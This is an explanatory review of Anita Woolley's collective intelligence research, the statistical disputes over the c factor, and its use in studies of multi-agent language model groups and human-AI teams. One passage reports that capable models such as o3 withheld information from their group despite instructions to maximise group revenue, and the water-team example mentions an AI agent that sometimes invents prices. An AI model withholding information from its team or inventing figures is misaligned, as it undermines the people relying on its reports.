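# Anita Williams Woolley's collective intelligence research and its influence on human–AI systems

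## What the c factor measures and why it is disputed

Anita Williams Woolley is an organisational psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how well people think and work in groups. Her two best-known ideas are the c factor and the transactive systems model. The c factor is a general ability that shows in a group's performance across many different tasks. She developed the model with her former doctoral student Pranav Gupta to explain that ability by how group members coordinate memory, attention and reasoning.

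Researchers who design AI systems for teams have taken up both ideas. The model presupposes the c factor, since it is meant to explain a general group ability. Psychologists still disagree about whether groups have such an ability beyond the intelligence of their members. Much of the disagreement is about a few correlations and how to interpret them.

### Collective intelligence in Woolley's sense

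In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues defined collective intelligence as "the general ability of the group to perform a wide variety of tasks". The evidence for such an ability is that groups that do well on one task tend to do well on others. In a chapter for the OECD, Woolley contrasts the study of this general ability with traditional research on what makes a team good at one particular task.

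The phrase has two other common meanings. One is the wisdom of crowds, in which someone pools judgments that people made independently. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) describes how Kosinski and colleagues gave individuals an online IQ test and then took the most frequent answer within randomly assembled sets of people. The individuals averaged an IQ of 122, and sets of twelve scored the equivalent of 145, although their members had not communicated.

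The other meaning is synergy. Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, distinguish weak synergy, where a team beats its average member, from strong synergy, where it beats its best one. Both compare a group with its own members, whereas the c factor compares groups with each other. A group could therefore rank first on c and still do worse than its best member would have done alone, so Woolley's claim does not establish whether working in a group is better than working separately.

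### The 2010 experiments

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists call the factor behind this pattern general intelligence, or g. Woolley and colleagues applied Spearman's statistical method to groups of two to five people, with 699 participants in total.

In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The researchers drew the tasks from a standard classification that covers generating ideas, choosing, negotiating and executing. Each group brainstormed, solved visual matrix-reasoning puzzles, reached a joint moral judgment, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed a text together. The scores on these five tasks correlated as follows.

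| | Brainstorming | Matrix reasoning | Moral reasoning | Shopping trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | .30 | | | |
| Moral reasoning | .12 | .27 | | |
| Shopping trip | .21 | .38 | .18 | |
| Typing | .13 | .50 | .25 | .43 |

All ten correlations are positive and average .28. Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden variables that could produce such a table. With a single hidden variable, each task has a loading, which is the strength of its link to that variable. The predicted correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. Rowe and colleagues list the loadings for this study as .73 for matrix reasoning, .69 for typing, .57 for the shopping trip, .36 for moral reasoning and .32 for brainstorming. The product of the first two is .50 and the product of the last two is .12, and both match the correlations in the table.

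The first factor, which Woolley and colleagues named c, accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, and the next accounted for 18%. In a second study of 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%. A subset of those groups completed ten tasks, with similar results.

### What a first factor of 43% means

The percentage is easier to judge with a simplified case. Suppose there are k tasks, each with its scores rescaled to a variance of 1, so that the total variance is k. Suppose also that every pair of tasks correlates at r. The single combination of scores that captures the most variance is then the equally weighted one, and its share of the total is

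(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks and an average correlation of r = .28, the first component's share of the variance is 2.12/5, or 42%. The 43% in the first study is therefore close to a restatement of the average correlation. For a given average, differences in correlation between pairs of tasks can only raise the share. With r = 0 the share would still be 20%, because each of five unrelated tasks accounts for a fifth of the variance, so the baseline for the 43% is 20% rather than zero.

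Sampling error raises the baseline further. Woolley and colleagues used parallel analysis, which compares the factors in real data with those that random numbers produce. The resulting threshold was about 28% of the variance on five tasks. Only the first factor exceeded it, so the correlations were more than noise.

Woolley and colleagues also noted that 43% is within the 30–50% range typical of individual intelligence tests. This comparison is weaker evidence because the percentage depends partly on the number of tasks. With five tasks, an average correlation of .125 is enough to reach 30%, while ten tasks require .22. The 43% also includes some variance specific to single tasks. When Woolley and colleagues used a method that counts only shared variance, the first factor accounted for 31% in the first study and 35% in the second.

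None of these figures can show what causes the correlations. The same 43% would appear if groups with more intelligent members did better on every task, or if some groups tried harder throughout.

### Evidence that the factor belongs to the group

To separate c from members' intelligence, Woolley and colleagues tested each participant individually. Across both studies, c correlated at .15 with the group's average score and at .19 with its highest score, or 2% and 4% of the variance. Each group then did a more complex "criterion task" that was not used to calculate c. In the first study, the task was a game of checkers against a computer, and the result correlated at .52 with c and at .18 with average intelligence. In the second, it was an architectural design problem, and c again predicted performance while average intelligence added almost nothing. Among 63 people who did the design problem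 alone, however, individual intelligence correlated with performance at .33.

The first of these studies was small for detecting a correlation between members' average IQ and group performance. Three earlier meta-analyses of many kinds of teams put that correlation at .28. Rowe and colleagues calculated that a sample of 40 groups has a 42% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. With 152 groups, the chance is 94%.

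If intelligence did not explain c, what did? Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction failed to predict it. Three other measures succeeded:

- Social perceptiveness, meaning skill at inferring what others think or feel, correlated with c at .26. The researchers measured it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people see only the eye region of a face and choose the word that best describes the person's mental state.
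- Unequal speaking turns, which a subset of groups recorded with wearable badges, correlated with c at −.41. Groups in which a few people dominated the conversation did worse.
- The share of women in the group correlated with c at .23. Women scored higher on the Eyes test, and this difference largely accounted for the link.

When the researchers entered all three into one regression, only social perceptiveness, measured by the Eyes test, reached statistical significance, and only barely. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that many people score near the test's maximum, that its items often correlate weakly with one another and that it partly measures vocabulary. Vocabulary is a standard component of intelligence tests, so some of the link between the Eyes test and c may reflect individual intelligence.

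### The 2021 analysis of 22 studies

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, tested the claim on a much larger scale. Woolley was one of the five authors, as was Pranav Gupta. The paper, which appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, including students, military personnel and online gamers. Scores on different tasks correlated at .27 on average, and the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance. Both figures are almost the same as in 2010. (Woolley has since revisited the structure herself: Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, fit a hierarchical model with three factors to data of the same extent.)

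The newer result was that the strongest predictor of c is the collaboration process, which covers how much effort members make, how they coordinate and whether the work goes to those best at it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), process measures were about twice as important as members' individual skill. Social perceptiveness, the share of women, age diversity and group size also contributed.

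This finding matters for improving groups because managers and software designers can change how people divide up work more easily than they can change how clever those people are. However, the ranking came from machine-learning models that made predictions about observed groups, and no one randomly assigned some groups to improve their collaboration to test whether c also rose. Effort is also hard to separate from what it predicts. On a typing task, for example, a group that works harder produces more text, and its score is based on how much text it produces.

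### Members' IQ as a rival explanation

The most direct challenge came from Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta in 2017. (Shivani Gupta is not the Pranav Gupta who works with Woolley.) They ran three studies, with 26, 40 and 40 groups, and found the same statistical pattern, with a first factor that explained between 40% and 50% of the variance in each study. They attributed this pattern to the members' individual IQ, which accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Social perceptiveness, equal turn-taking and the share of women had no significant relationship with group scores.

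Part of the gap between 80% and 2% comes from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta gave their groups several tests that psychologists already use to measure individual intelligence, and intelligent members would be expected to help a group do well on those. Another part comes from the calculation. Their model raised the figure by linking IQ to the hidden factor behind the scores, which excludes the noise in each task.

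These differences do not fully explain the gap. In the first 2010 study, the scores of Woolley's groups on matrix puzzles had a correlation of only .19 with members' average intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found a correlation of .69 between members' average IQ and a group's score on the same type of puzzle. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between samples of 40 and 29 groups.

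The wider literature is split along similar lines. In the 2021 review by Rowe, Hattie and Hester, average IQ correlated with c at .10 in studies by Woolley and her collaborators and at .32 in studies by others. A correlation of .32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in c, far below Bates and Gupta's estimate but clearly above Woolley's.

The same review found that c predicted performance better than average IQ did. Across eight samples and 857 groups, c correlated at .26 with performance on later criterion tasks. Average IQ correlated at .06 across five samples, with a margin of error that includes zero. However, all but one of the studies behind the .26 came from Woolley and her colleagues, and the results varied widely between studies. The .06 is also strangely low compared with the .28 in the earlier meta-analyses, so something about these groups or criterion tasks seems to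 suppress the usual effect of intelligence.

### Weak loadings, low effort and nested data

Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six published samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and argued that c explains little of the variance on many of the tasks. The loadings from the first 2010 study illustrate how weakly general the factor is. Squaring a loading gives the share of a task's variance that c explains, which was 53% for matrix reasoning but 13% for moral reasoning and 10% for brainstorming.

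In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that their critics had misinterpreted this evidence, including, according to Janssens and colleagues, the way the tasks were scored. Rowe, Hattie and Hester, who are outside Woolley's group, provide a better defence. They calculated that c explains about 30% of the variance in an average task, well short of the 50% that some statisticians recommend, but a conventional test of individual intelligence also reached only 30% in one of their own samples, so the 50% standard would also count against g. They also found that 95% of 171 correlations between group tasks, drawn from 12 samples, were positive. The objection limits what an employer can infer from a c score about any single task, but it does not refute the factor.

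Credé and Howardson also argued that two statistical artifacts may have inflated even these modest correlations. The first is low effort. If a few groups barely try, they score badly on every task, which makes scores correlate across tasks. The second is the nesting of individuals within groups. A group with able members has an advantage on every task, so scores will correlate even if there is no group-level factor. In simulations, they showed that removing the variance due to individuals could leave no common variance for c to explain.

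Woolley, Kim and Malone replied that the data did not support either explanation, and that the simulation's assumptions did not fit most of the tasks groups had done. They agreed that measures of collective intelligence needed improvement.

In their 2021 analysis, Riedl and colleagues count effort as part of the collaboration process and treat it as a cause of collective intelligence, while Credé and Howardson treat a lack of effort as contaminating the scores. Both teams accept that effort could make scores rise and fall together. Whether that is an artifact depends on what one wants to measure. A manager may care very much that a group reliably tries, but few people would call trying a form of intelligence. The nesting problem is harder to answer because settling it requires statistical models that separate the individual and group levels, and Rowe, Hattie and Hester found that most studies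 had too few groups to run these models reliably.

### One factor or two

The 2024 study by Rowe, Hattie and Munro is the most recent attempt by independent researchers to repeat the original design with groups larger than pairs. It involved 85 Australian university students in 29 groups. The researchers chose tasks closer to those in IQ tests: two vocabulary tests, matrix puzzles, brainstorming, and questions about a short film that tested memory and attention. They concluded that two factors described the scores better than one. They called these collective fluid intelligence, which covered new problems, and collective crystallised intelligence, which covered acquired knowledge.

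The evidence for a second factor is weak. The chi-square statistic, which is lower when a model fits the data better, was 10.25 for one factor (with 5 degrees of freedom) and 6.93 for two (with 4). The improvement of 3.3 is less than the 3.84 that the conventional test requires to justify an extra parameter. Neither model fitted well on other common measures, and a separate analysis suggested three factors. The critics did roughly reproduce the original pattern of raw correlations, with an average correlation between tasks of .26, against Woolley's .28.

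They did not reproduce its predictors. Social perceptiveness, speaking turns and the share of women all lacked a significant relationship with group scores, and the last two pointed in the opposite direction from 2010. Social perceptiveness is a less clear failure. It correlated with the total group score at .27, almost exactly the original figure, but 29 groups are too few to distinguish such a correlation from chance. (With the two separate factors the correlations were weaker, at .09 and .13.)

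Group scores also did not predict performance on a survival exercise set on the moon. They did predict grades on group assignments, at .47, among the 30 students who volunteered their results. Individual IQ predicted the same grades nearly as well, at .40.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro also criticised the PNAS analysis for using only studies that its authors had run with their own online test battery and leaving out other published work, most of which had reached different conclusions. This complaint is serious because a large sample reduces random error but cannot correct for bias from methods that all the studies share, such as the choice of tasks or the way of scoring them. The 2021 review counted every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to find the factor as a success and every independent attempt as a partial or complete failure. But it included Bates and Gupta among the failures even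 though they found one dominant factor and disputed only its source.

### What survives the dispute

Researchers on both sides of the dispute find that groups that do well on one task tend, modestly, to do well on others, with average correlations of .26 to .28 in the 2010, 2021 and 2024 data. This tendency may not extend to every kind of work. Graf-Drasch and colleagues' review of 21 experiments, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, those with a clear route to a correct answer. Tasks that involve conflict, planning or creativity produced several factors, and many of the problems that organisations give teams are of this kind.

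The claim that c is largely independent of members' intelligence is much weaker. It rests mainly on Woolley's own studies, and independent estimates of the overlap range from moderate to nearly complete. The word "intelligence" is also open to question. In a meta-analysis of 138 studies, LePine and colleagues found a general factor for teamwork quality that correlated with team performance at .27, about as well as c predicts performance on criterion tasks. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that Woolley's test measures this kind of teamwork quality. Their interpretation fits the finding that collaboration process is the best predictor of c, and most of the practical advice would still hold if they are right.

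Rowe, Hattie and Munro propose giving parallel versions of the same validated tests to individuals and to groups, to see whether any common variance remains once the individual scores are accounted for. This experiment could settle the dispute, but it would need more groups and more tasks than most studies have had. According to Rowe, Hattie and Hester, a proper test of a general factor requires at least nine tasks, and only 2 of the 19 samples they reviewed had that many.

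## How the c factor was applied to online teams and AI agents

Researchers in human–computer interaction and AI took up the c factor although psychologists had not agreed on its cause. They have used it in three ways. Some cite it to motivate other research, usually as support for the idea that interaction matters more than individual talent. Others test whether its predictors, such as the ability to infer what teammates think, also matter in a new kind of group. A few repeat the measurement by giving many groups the same varied tasks and checking whether one factor links the scores. Only this third approach can show that a new kind of group has a c factor.

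### Online teams

Woolley and her collaborators repeated the measurement with online teams. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, randomly assigned 68 four-person groups to work either around a table or through text chat. Members of the chat groups sat apart in a large room and did not know who their teammates were. Each group spent about an hour on a set of tasks that added memory and pattern detection to the types used in the 2010 study. The first factor accounted for 49% of the variance in the face-to-face groups and 41% in the online groups, so the pattern also held when members communicated only by text.

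The groups' average scores on the Eyes test correlated with c at .53 face to face and .55 online, although the online members never saw each other's eyes. Engel and colleagues concluded that the test measures a broad skill in social reasoning. However, it also partly measures vocabulary, which would help in text chat too. It is also uncertain whether the test predicts c equally well in both settings, because with 32 and 36 groups, either correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .7.

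Young Ji Kim and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes a Strong Team?*, took this research from the laboratory to League of Legends, an online battle game for teams of five. They gave existing teams a collective intelligence test and compared the scores with the teams' rankings in the game. Teams with higher scores ranked higher, even after allowing for how much they had played together. Unlike in earlier studies, tacit coordination mattered more than talk. A game ranking is a more realistic outcome than a laboratory exercise, but these players had chosen their own teammates, so strong players may simply have teamed up with each other.

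Tomprou and colleagues (2021), in *Speaking out of turn*, tested whether video helps people who work apart. They randomly assigned 99 pairs to communicate with sound alone or with sound and video. Video had no significant overall effect on collective intelligence, despite the subtitle's claim that video conferencing reduces it. Pairs without video synchronised their voices and speaking turns better, and pairs that did this scored higher. Any harm from video is therefore indirect, and random assignment supports a causal claim only about video's effect on speech. Some other factor may have led certain pairs both to synchronise better and to score higher.

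### A c factor for groups of AI agents

Zhou and colleagues came closest to repeating Woolley's measurement in AI, in a July 2026 paper in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. They built 108 agent groups, in which several copies or kinds of large language model (LLM) exchange messages to solve a task. The groups used eight models and three topologies, which are patterns of links that determine which agents can message which others.

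Each group completed five tasks. Scores on the tasks correlated at .55 on average, about twice the .28 that Woolley found in human groups, and the first factor accounted for 66.3% of the variance. These two results are again nearly equivalent, because if every pair of tasks correlated at .55, the first factor would account for 64%.

To turn the factor into a score for each group, one first standardises the results on each task, so that 0 is the average group and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The raw score is then an average weighted by the loadings, and the last step puts it on the familiar IQ scale:

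raw score = sum of (loading × task result) / sum of loadings

final score = 100 + 15 × (raw score − mean raw score) / standard deviation of raw scores

Suppose the five loadings are .9, .9, .5, .9 and .5, and one group's standardised results are 1, 1, 0, 1 and −1. The weighted sum is .9 + .9 + 0 + .9 − .5 = 2.2. Dividing by the sum of the loadings, 3.7, gives a raw score of 0.59. A plain average of the five results is lower, at 0.40, because it gives full weight to the group's one bad result, which came on a task with a low loading. If the mean raw score is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the group's final score is about 111.

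A score of 111 describes a group's performance relative to the other groups in the sample. Adding weaker groups to the sample would raise the score even if the group worked no better.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test. Researchers usually run such a test because a score built from all five tasks will correlate with each of them by construction. Computing the factor from four tasks and using it to predict the fifth removes this circularity. They report an average gain of 4.6% on unseen tasks, which suggests the factor has some practical use. A more demanding test would measure that gain against groups picked simply because their members perform well alone.

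### Does the AI factor belong to the group?

The analogy with people is weakest in how the groups are composed. Each group in the 2010 experiments consisted of different people, but Zhou and colleagues' 108 groups share eight models, so one strong model can raise the scores of every group that contains it, on every task. Credé and Howardson raised a less severe form of this nesting problem for human groups. For differences that come from the models, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 108.

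Suppose a group's result on each task is the average ability of its members plus random noise, so that working together contributes nothing. If differences in average ability account for 55% of the variance in each task and noise accounts for the rest, every pair of tasks will correlate at .55. Zhou and colleagues observed the same correlation, which in this example arises without any group-level ability. Leaving out one task at a time would not reveal that group-level ability is absent, because the same strong models would also do well on the omitted task. Researchers would have to leave out every group containing a particular model and then predict how those groups perform.

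Individual models differ in general ability. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that one factor accounted for 66% of the variance in test scores across individual language models, compared with 40–50% in typical human samples. According to the paper, a narrow choice of tests may have inflated the figure. It is close to Zhou and colleagues' 66.3%, but this may be a coincidence, because both percentages depend on which tasks were used and how many. Still, the simplest explanation for a strong general factor in groups of models is that it reflects differences in their members' general ability.

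There is also evidence that a group's performance depends on more than its members' ability. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 model reached only 17% of the best possible collective performance, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both had the same instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by doing so. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) likewise reports that models that do well alone often do worse together, and that letting the stronger agent start often helps. A test using such tasks might find a general cooperative ability that differs from the general ability of single models.

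AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to settle the matter. The comparison that Rowe, Hattie and Munro proposed for people is easy to make with models, because a researcher can run a fresh copy of each model alone on the same tasks its group will face. Researchers can also keep the members fixed and change only the topology. If one topology improved results on all five tasks with the same members, the improvement would have to come from how the group works.

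Zhou and colleagues also ranked possible predictors of the group score. One was skill congruence, the correlation between an agent's ability and its number of links. It adapts the earlier finding that human groups do better when work goes to the members best at it. For example, if three agents with abilities of .5, .6 and .9 are linked in a line, skill congruence is .97 when the strongest agent is in the middle and −.69 when the weakest is.

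Skill congruence, however, is a correlation between agents' ability and their number of links, so it is undefined when either is the same for every agent. Ability is the same if all the agents are copies of one model, and the number of links is the same if every agent is linked to every other. The predictor's rank therefore depends on whether Zhou and colleagues dropped such groups or gave them a placeholder value. Dropping them would limit the result to groups that mix models and whose agents have different numbers of links. A placeholder of zero would treat an undefined correlation as no correlation, so the predictor would partly reflect whether a group mixed models and how its agents were linked.

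The ranking may also soon be outdated. The eight models are no longer current, and groups of stronger models may fail for different reasons, as the experiments with o3 suggest.

### Theory of mind in a guessing game

Christoph Riedl, who led the 2021 analysis of human groups, turned one of c's predictors into an instruction for AI agents. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), he had groups of ten agents play a game in which each agent proposes a whole number and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses or communicate, and they do not know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

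Groups do poorly at the game when all their agents think alike. Suppose the target is 100 and ten agents each guess 15, for a total of 150. If they all then drop to 5, the total falls to 50, and the group can swing back and forth indefinitely. It does better if some agents adjust their guesses while others keep theirs the same. Human groups reliably solve the game by settling into these roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The first gave agents only the rules, the second added a persona with an occupation and personality for each agent, and the third also told them to think about what other agents might do. This instruction imitates theory of mind, which the Eyes test is meant to measure.

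To detect coordination, Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that can be obtained from several agents' behaviour together but not from any one agent's behaviour alone. For example, if a lamp lights only when two switches are in different positions, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit unless you also know the position of the other. Riedl found synergy in all three conditions. On one of the main measures, though, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed a 5% significance test, fewer than expected by chance alone. The evidence on that measure comes from pooling many groups.

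Agents with personas developed more distinct and stable habits than agents without them, and adding the theory-of-mind instruction strengthened this effect. The behaviour of sets of three agents carried significant information about how far the group would be from its target in the next round only when the agents had this instruction. But the success rate did not differ significantly across the three conditions. The instruction's indirect effect on success, through synergy, fell just short of significance (p = .053).

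The borrowed predictor therefore changed how the agents coordinated but did not clearly make them better at the game. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and found similar coordination in three of them, while the smallest, Llama 8B, largely failed to escape the swings. These experiments used only one game, so they cannot show whether some groups of agents have a general ability.

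*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) applies research on how networks affect human groups to artificial agents, using 30 mathematical tasks with 250 trials each. The result in its title fits poorly with a single factor. If specialists do better on some tasks and generalists on others, a group's composition can help it on one task and hurt it on another, which lowers the correlations between tasks that c depends on.

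### The Superminds Test

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Woolley's work as motivation but tests a different idea. It studies MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. It defines collective intelligence as a group outperforming its best member, which Janssens and colleagues call strong synergy, but credits the definition to Woolley. MoltBook is also a single group, so no study of it alone could find or refute a c factor.

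Li and colleagues planted agents that looked like ordinary users and posted problems at three levels of difficulty:

- On 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, the discussions reached the right answer 0.14% of the time. Two models that often power MoltBook's agents scored 7.0% and 15.7% when asked directly.
- On 103 school arithmetic problems, the planted agents spread the necessary facts over several comments. Ninety-three posts received no outside reply. Of the 12 replies that attempted a solution, 11 were correct.
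- On 50 posts that asked agents to continue counting from a number, 35 received no reply. Only 6 of the 17 comments on the others continued the sequence correctly.

The enormous gap on the exam questions is mostly due to a lack of replies, since 98.4% of those posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussions got 3 right, while the two models working alone got 5 and 7 right, a difference too small to prove much. The arithmetic results are clearer because the agents that tried could combine other agents' facts. Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers alone do not produce collective intelligence, which is well supported for MoltBook. The results don't show how capable these agents would be as a group if they had a reason to work together.

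### When several agents do better than one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made a much more controlled comparison in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The lead author is Yubin Kim, not the Young Ji Kim of the League of Legends study. A longer preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the details. The researchers mention work on human teams as motivation, but they ask when a group of agents outperforms one agent rather than whether some groups are generally better than others.

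The researchers tested 260 configurations, using nine models, six sets of tasks and five arrangements of agents. One arrangement was a single agent, and the other four were groups. Agents worked separately in the first kind of group, debated as equals in the second, and followed a lead agent in the third. The fourth kind had a lead agent and some direct exchange between the other agents. The researchers kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same throughout.

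The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, groups with a lead agent scored 63%, against 35% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. The work was easy to divide, because one agent could read regulatory filings while another followed the news. On a planning task in Minecraft, a game in which players craft objects step by step, all four kinds of group did worse than a single agent, and groups of separate agents did 70% worse. Each step depended on the one before, and messages between agents used up the budget. Across all tasks, groups did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent.

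Kim and colleagues also found that groups tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They derived this threshold from a regression in which the effect of adding agents depends on how well one agent does alone. The effect changes sign at a ratio of two coefficients, .040/.236. The exact threshold is uncertain because the first coefficient is not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, on a set of office tasks where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, debating agents still gained 5.6%.

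The evidence for the general pattern is stronger than the evidence for the 45% threshold. On two sets of software and computer-administration problems, the threshold correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. The published paper describes it as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the threshold on agents that handle users' requests under a written policy, and found that a single agent did better than a group at every capability level. But only two of the conditions were clearly below 45%, where groups should help, so this was a weak test of that range.

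Some apparent benefits of groups also come from getting several attempts at a problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates this with data from Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of model and task. One model answering once was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among five answers, with no debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so debate did better than a single answer but worse than voting alone. The gain from voting is a wisdom-of-crowds effect, like the one Kosinski and colleagues found in people.

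Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent receives the same evidence, messages between them cannot add information about the answer, although they may still help a model reason better. Communication should be more useful when agents know different things. He tested debate under that condition with a hidden-profile task, in which each agent holds only some of the facts needed to choose correctly among four options. The debating agents did worse than random guessing.

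## The transactive systems model as a design for human–AI teams

The transactive systems model describes how members of a group who hold different facts find out who knows what, and how they keep track of who is busy and who wants what. Pranav Gupta set out the model in his dissertation, *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence* (2022). Woolley chaired his doctoral committee and worked with him on the main chapters, and the two later presented the model to psychologists in *Understanding Collective Intelligence* (2024).

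The model uses a broader definition of collective intelligence than the 2010 one. *Understanding Collective Intelligence* defines it as the ability to solve a wide range of problems over time while conditions change. A group that does well on five varied tasks in an afternoon meets the 2010 definition, but those tasks don't test how it would cope if its workload doubled or a member left. The c factor is therefore an incomplete measure of what the model is meant to explain.

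### Three systems with the same structure

The oldest part of the model is the transactive memory system, in which a group uses shared knowledge of who knows what to store and retrieve information. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed it in the 1980s to explain how couples divide the work of remembering. Gupta and Woolley added systems for attention and reasoning with the same structure. In each system, members keep a mental directory of one another, which they update as people change. They use it to allocate information or work to the right member and to retrieve what they need from that member later.

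| | Memory | Attention | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one member does | Stores and recalls knowledge | Focuses on some tasks and ignores others | Ranks personal goals and decides which to pursue |
| What members must know about each other | Who knows what | Who is doing what | Who values what |
| What they exchange | Information and questions | Tasks and requests for joint working time | Views on priorities and commitments of effort |
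| Signs that the system works | Members specialise and trust each other's expertise | Effort goes to urgent work, with bursts of joint activity | Goals are clear and members stay committed |
| Main problem it handles | Tasks that combine many kinds of knowledge | Heavy workload | Changing goals and members who may leave |

Ishani Aggarwal, another of Woolley's collaborators, helped lay the groundwork for the model. With Woolley and Young Ji Kim, she linked transactive memory to collective intelligence in human groups. She has also studied differences in how team members take in and organise information, known as cognitive style diversity. A 2015 handbook chapter she wrote with Woolley and Thomas Malone discussed transactive memory, shared attention and the alignment of personal with group motives, which resemble the three parts of the later model. Her influence on AI research is mostly indirect,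 through researchers who cite this work on human teams, but a 2023 paper she wrote with other colleagues combined a study of human teams with expert interviews about human–AI teams.

### One team with an AI member

Suppose three people in a city's water department are planning how to replace old lead pipes. Dana is an engineer, Omar manages the budget and Ines deals with residents. Their fourth member is an AI agent that can read the team's files, calendars and messages.

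When a laboratory report on water samples arrives, the agent sends it to Dana, because people remember new information best when they can connect it to what they already know. When Omar later asks whether treating the water would cost less than replacing pipes, the agent directs him to Dana. After several good answers, Omar stops checking what she tells him. The agent also has an entry in everyone's directory, as the team learns that it finds old permits reliably but sometimes invents prices.

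Then a water main bursts, and Dana has six urgent jobs. If the team still sent her every technical question, her work would pile up while Ines had spare time. The agent can see both workloads, so it suggests that Ines take over the routine sample records. It also finds half an hour when everyone is free to discuss the one decision that needs all three. They work separately before and after that meeting, so their joint activity comes in bursts, which is a sign of a working attention system.

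The plan still stalls because Ines wants to start with schools and Omar wants to start with the cheapest streets, but neither has said so. The agent notices that Ines has stopped commenting on drafts and suggests that the team discuss its priorities. They agree to do the schools first and let Omar choose the order of the remaining streets. Ines starts contributing again because the plan now includes something she cares about.

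The example also shows why the three systems have to balance each other. Sending work to the best expert creates bottlenecks, while spreading it evenly gives some of it to people who do it badly. A team could get this balance right and still fail because its members did not care about the goal.

### Testing the model on simulated and real teams

Gupta first tested the model on simulated groups of six agents. The agents' skills improved with use and faded after 30 idle time steps, and switching to a skill they had not used recently took them a time step. Groups that coordinated both memory and attention did best in all four combinations of workload and task complexity. When every task required six different skills, groups with only a memory system did better than those with only an attention system if the workload was light, and worse if it was heavy. In a further experiment, agents whose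 needs went unmet worked at half effort, and adding a reasoning system improved results.

These results depend heavily on rules that Gupta wrote. If dissatisfied agents halve their effort, a system that spots and helps them will almost certainly raise output. The simulation shows that the proposed mechanisms can produce the predicted patterns, which was its stated purpose, but people may coordinate in other ways.

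Gupta then analysed 18 months of activity by 476 open-source software teams, measuring collective intelligence by how well each team maintained its code quality. Teams with heavier workloads had lower-quality code, but the difference was smaller among teams that labelled tasks to direct each other's attention and worked in bursts. Teams whose contributors kept coming back also had better code, which Gupta counts as support for the reasoning system. This evidence is weaker because he assumed that every project faced a high risk of losing contributors, so he could not test whether the system matters more when the risk is greater. Successful projects may also find it easier to keep contributors.

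Memory had no detectable effect on code quality. Gupta measured memory by how far groups of contributors specialised in different parts of the code, and its correlation with quality was .00. His explanation is that the need to combine knowledge was not a serious threat to these projects, so a good memory system had little to protect against. That is possible, but this test still does not support the best-established part of the model.

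A 2025 reanalysis by Kommol and colleagues favours a model in which a general factor sits above three narrower ones, which they interpret as collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model fitted best in established groups, whose members had had time to learn about each other, as the theory predicts. However, they used the same 22 studies as the 2021 analysis, so their result is not independent confirmation.

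The fit is also weak evidence for the general factor. The three narrower factors have three correlations with one another, and a general factor above them has three loadings to explain those correlations, so it can usually reproduce them exactly. The evidence therefore supports the three-way split more than the general ability. The split does not show that members keep directories of one another, since people's individual memory, attention and reasoning could produce a similar pattern in group scores.

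### COHUMAIN and its three roles for AI

Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, extended the model to groups that include AI. Woolley was one of the four authors. They called the research programme COHUMAIN, short for Collective Human-Machine Intelligence, and argued that it must solve four core problems:

- How do members form a picture of each other's goals, beliefs and preferences?
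- How do they bring differing goals into line through interactions they can trust?
- How do members form a picture of each other's knowledge, skills and capacity for work?
- How do they develop shared habits for coordinating those resources as they change?

The reasoning system addresses the two problems about goals, and the memory and attention systems address the two about resources. In the water team, Dana and the agent each have to learn what the other can do. Gupta and colleagues found much less research on machines' understanding of people than on people's understanding of machines.

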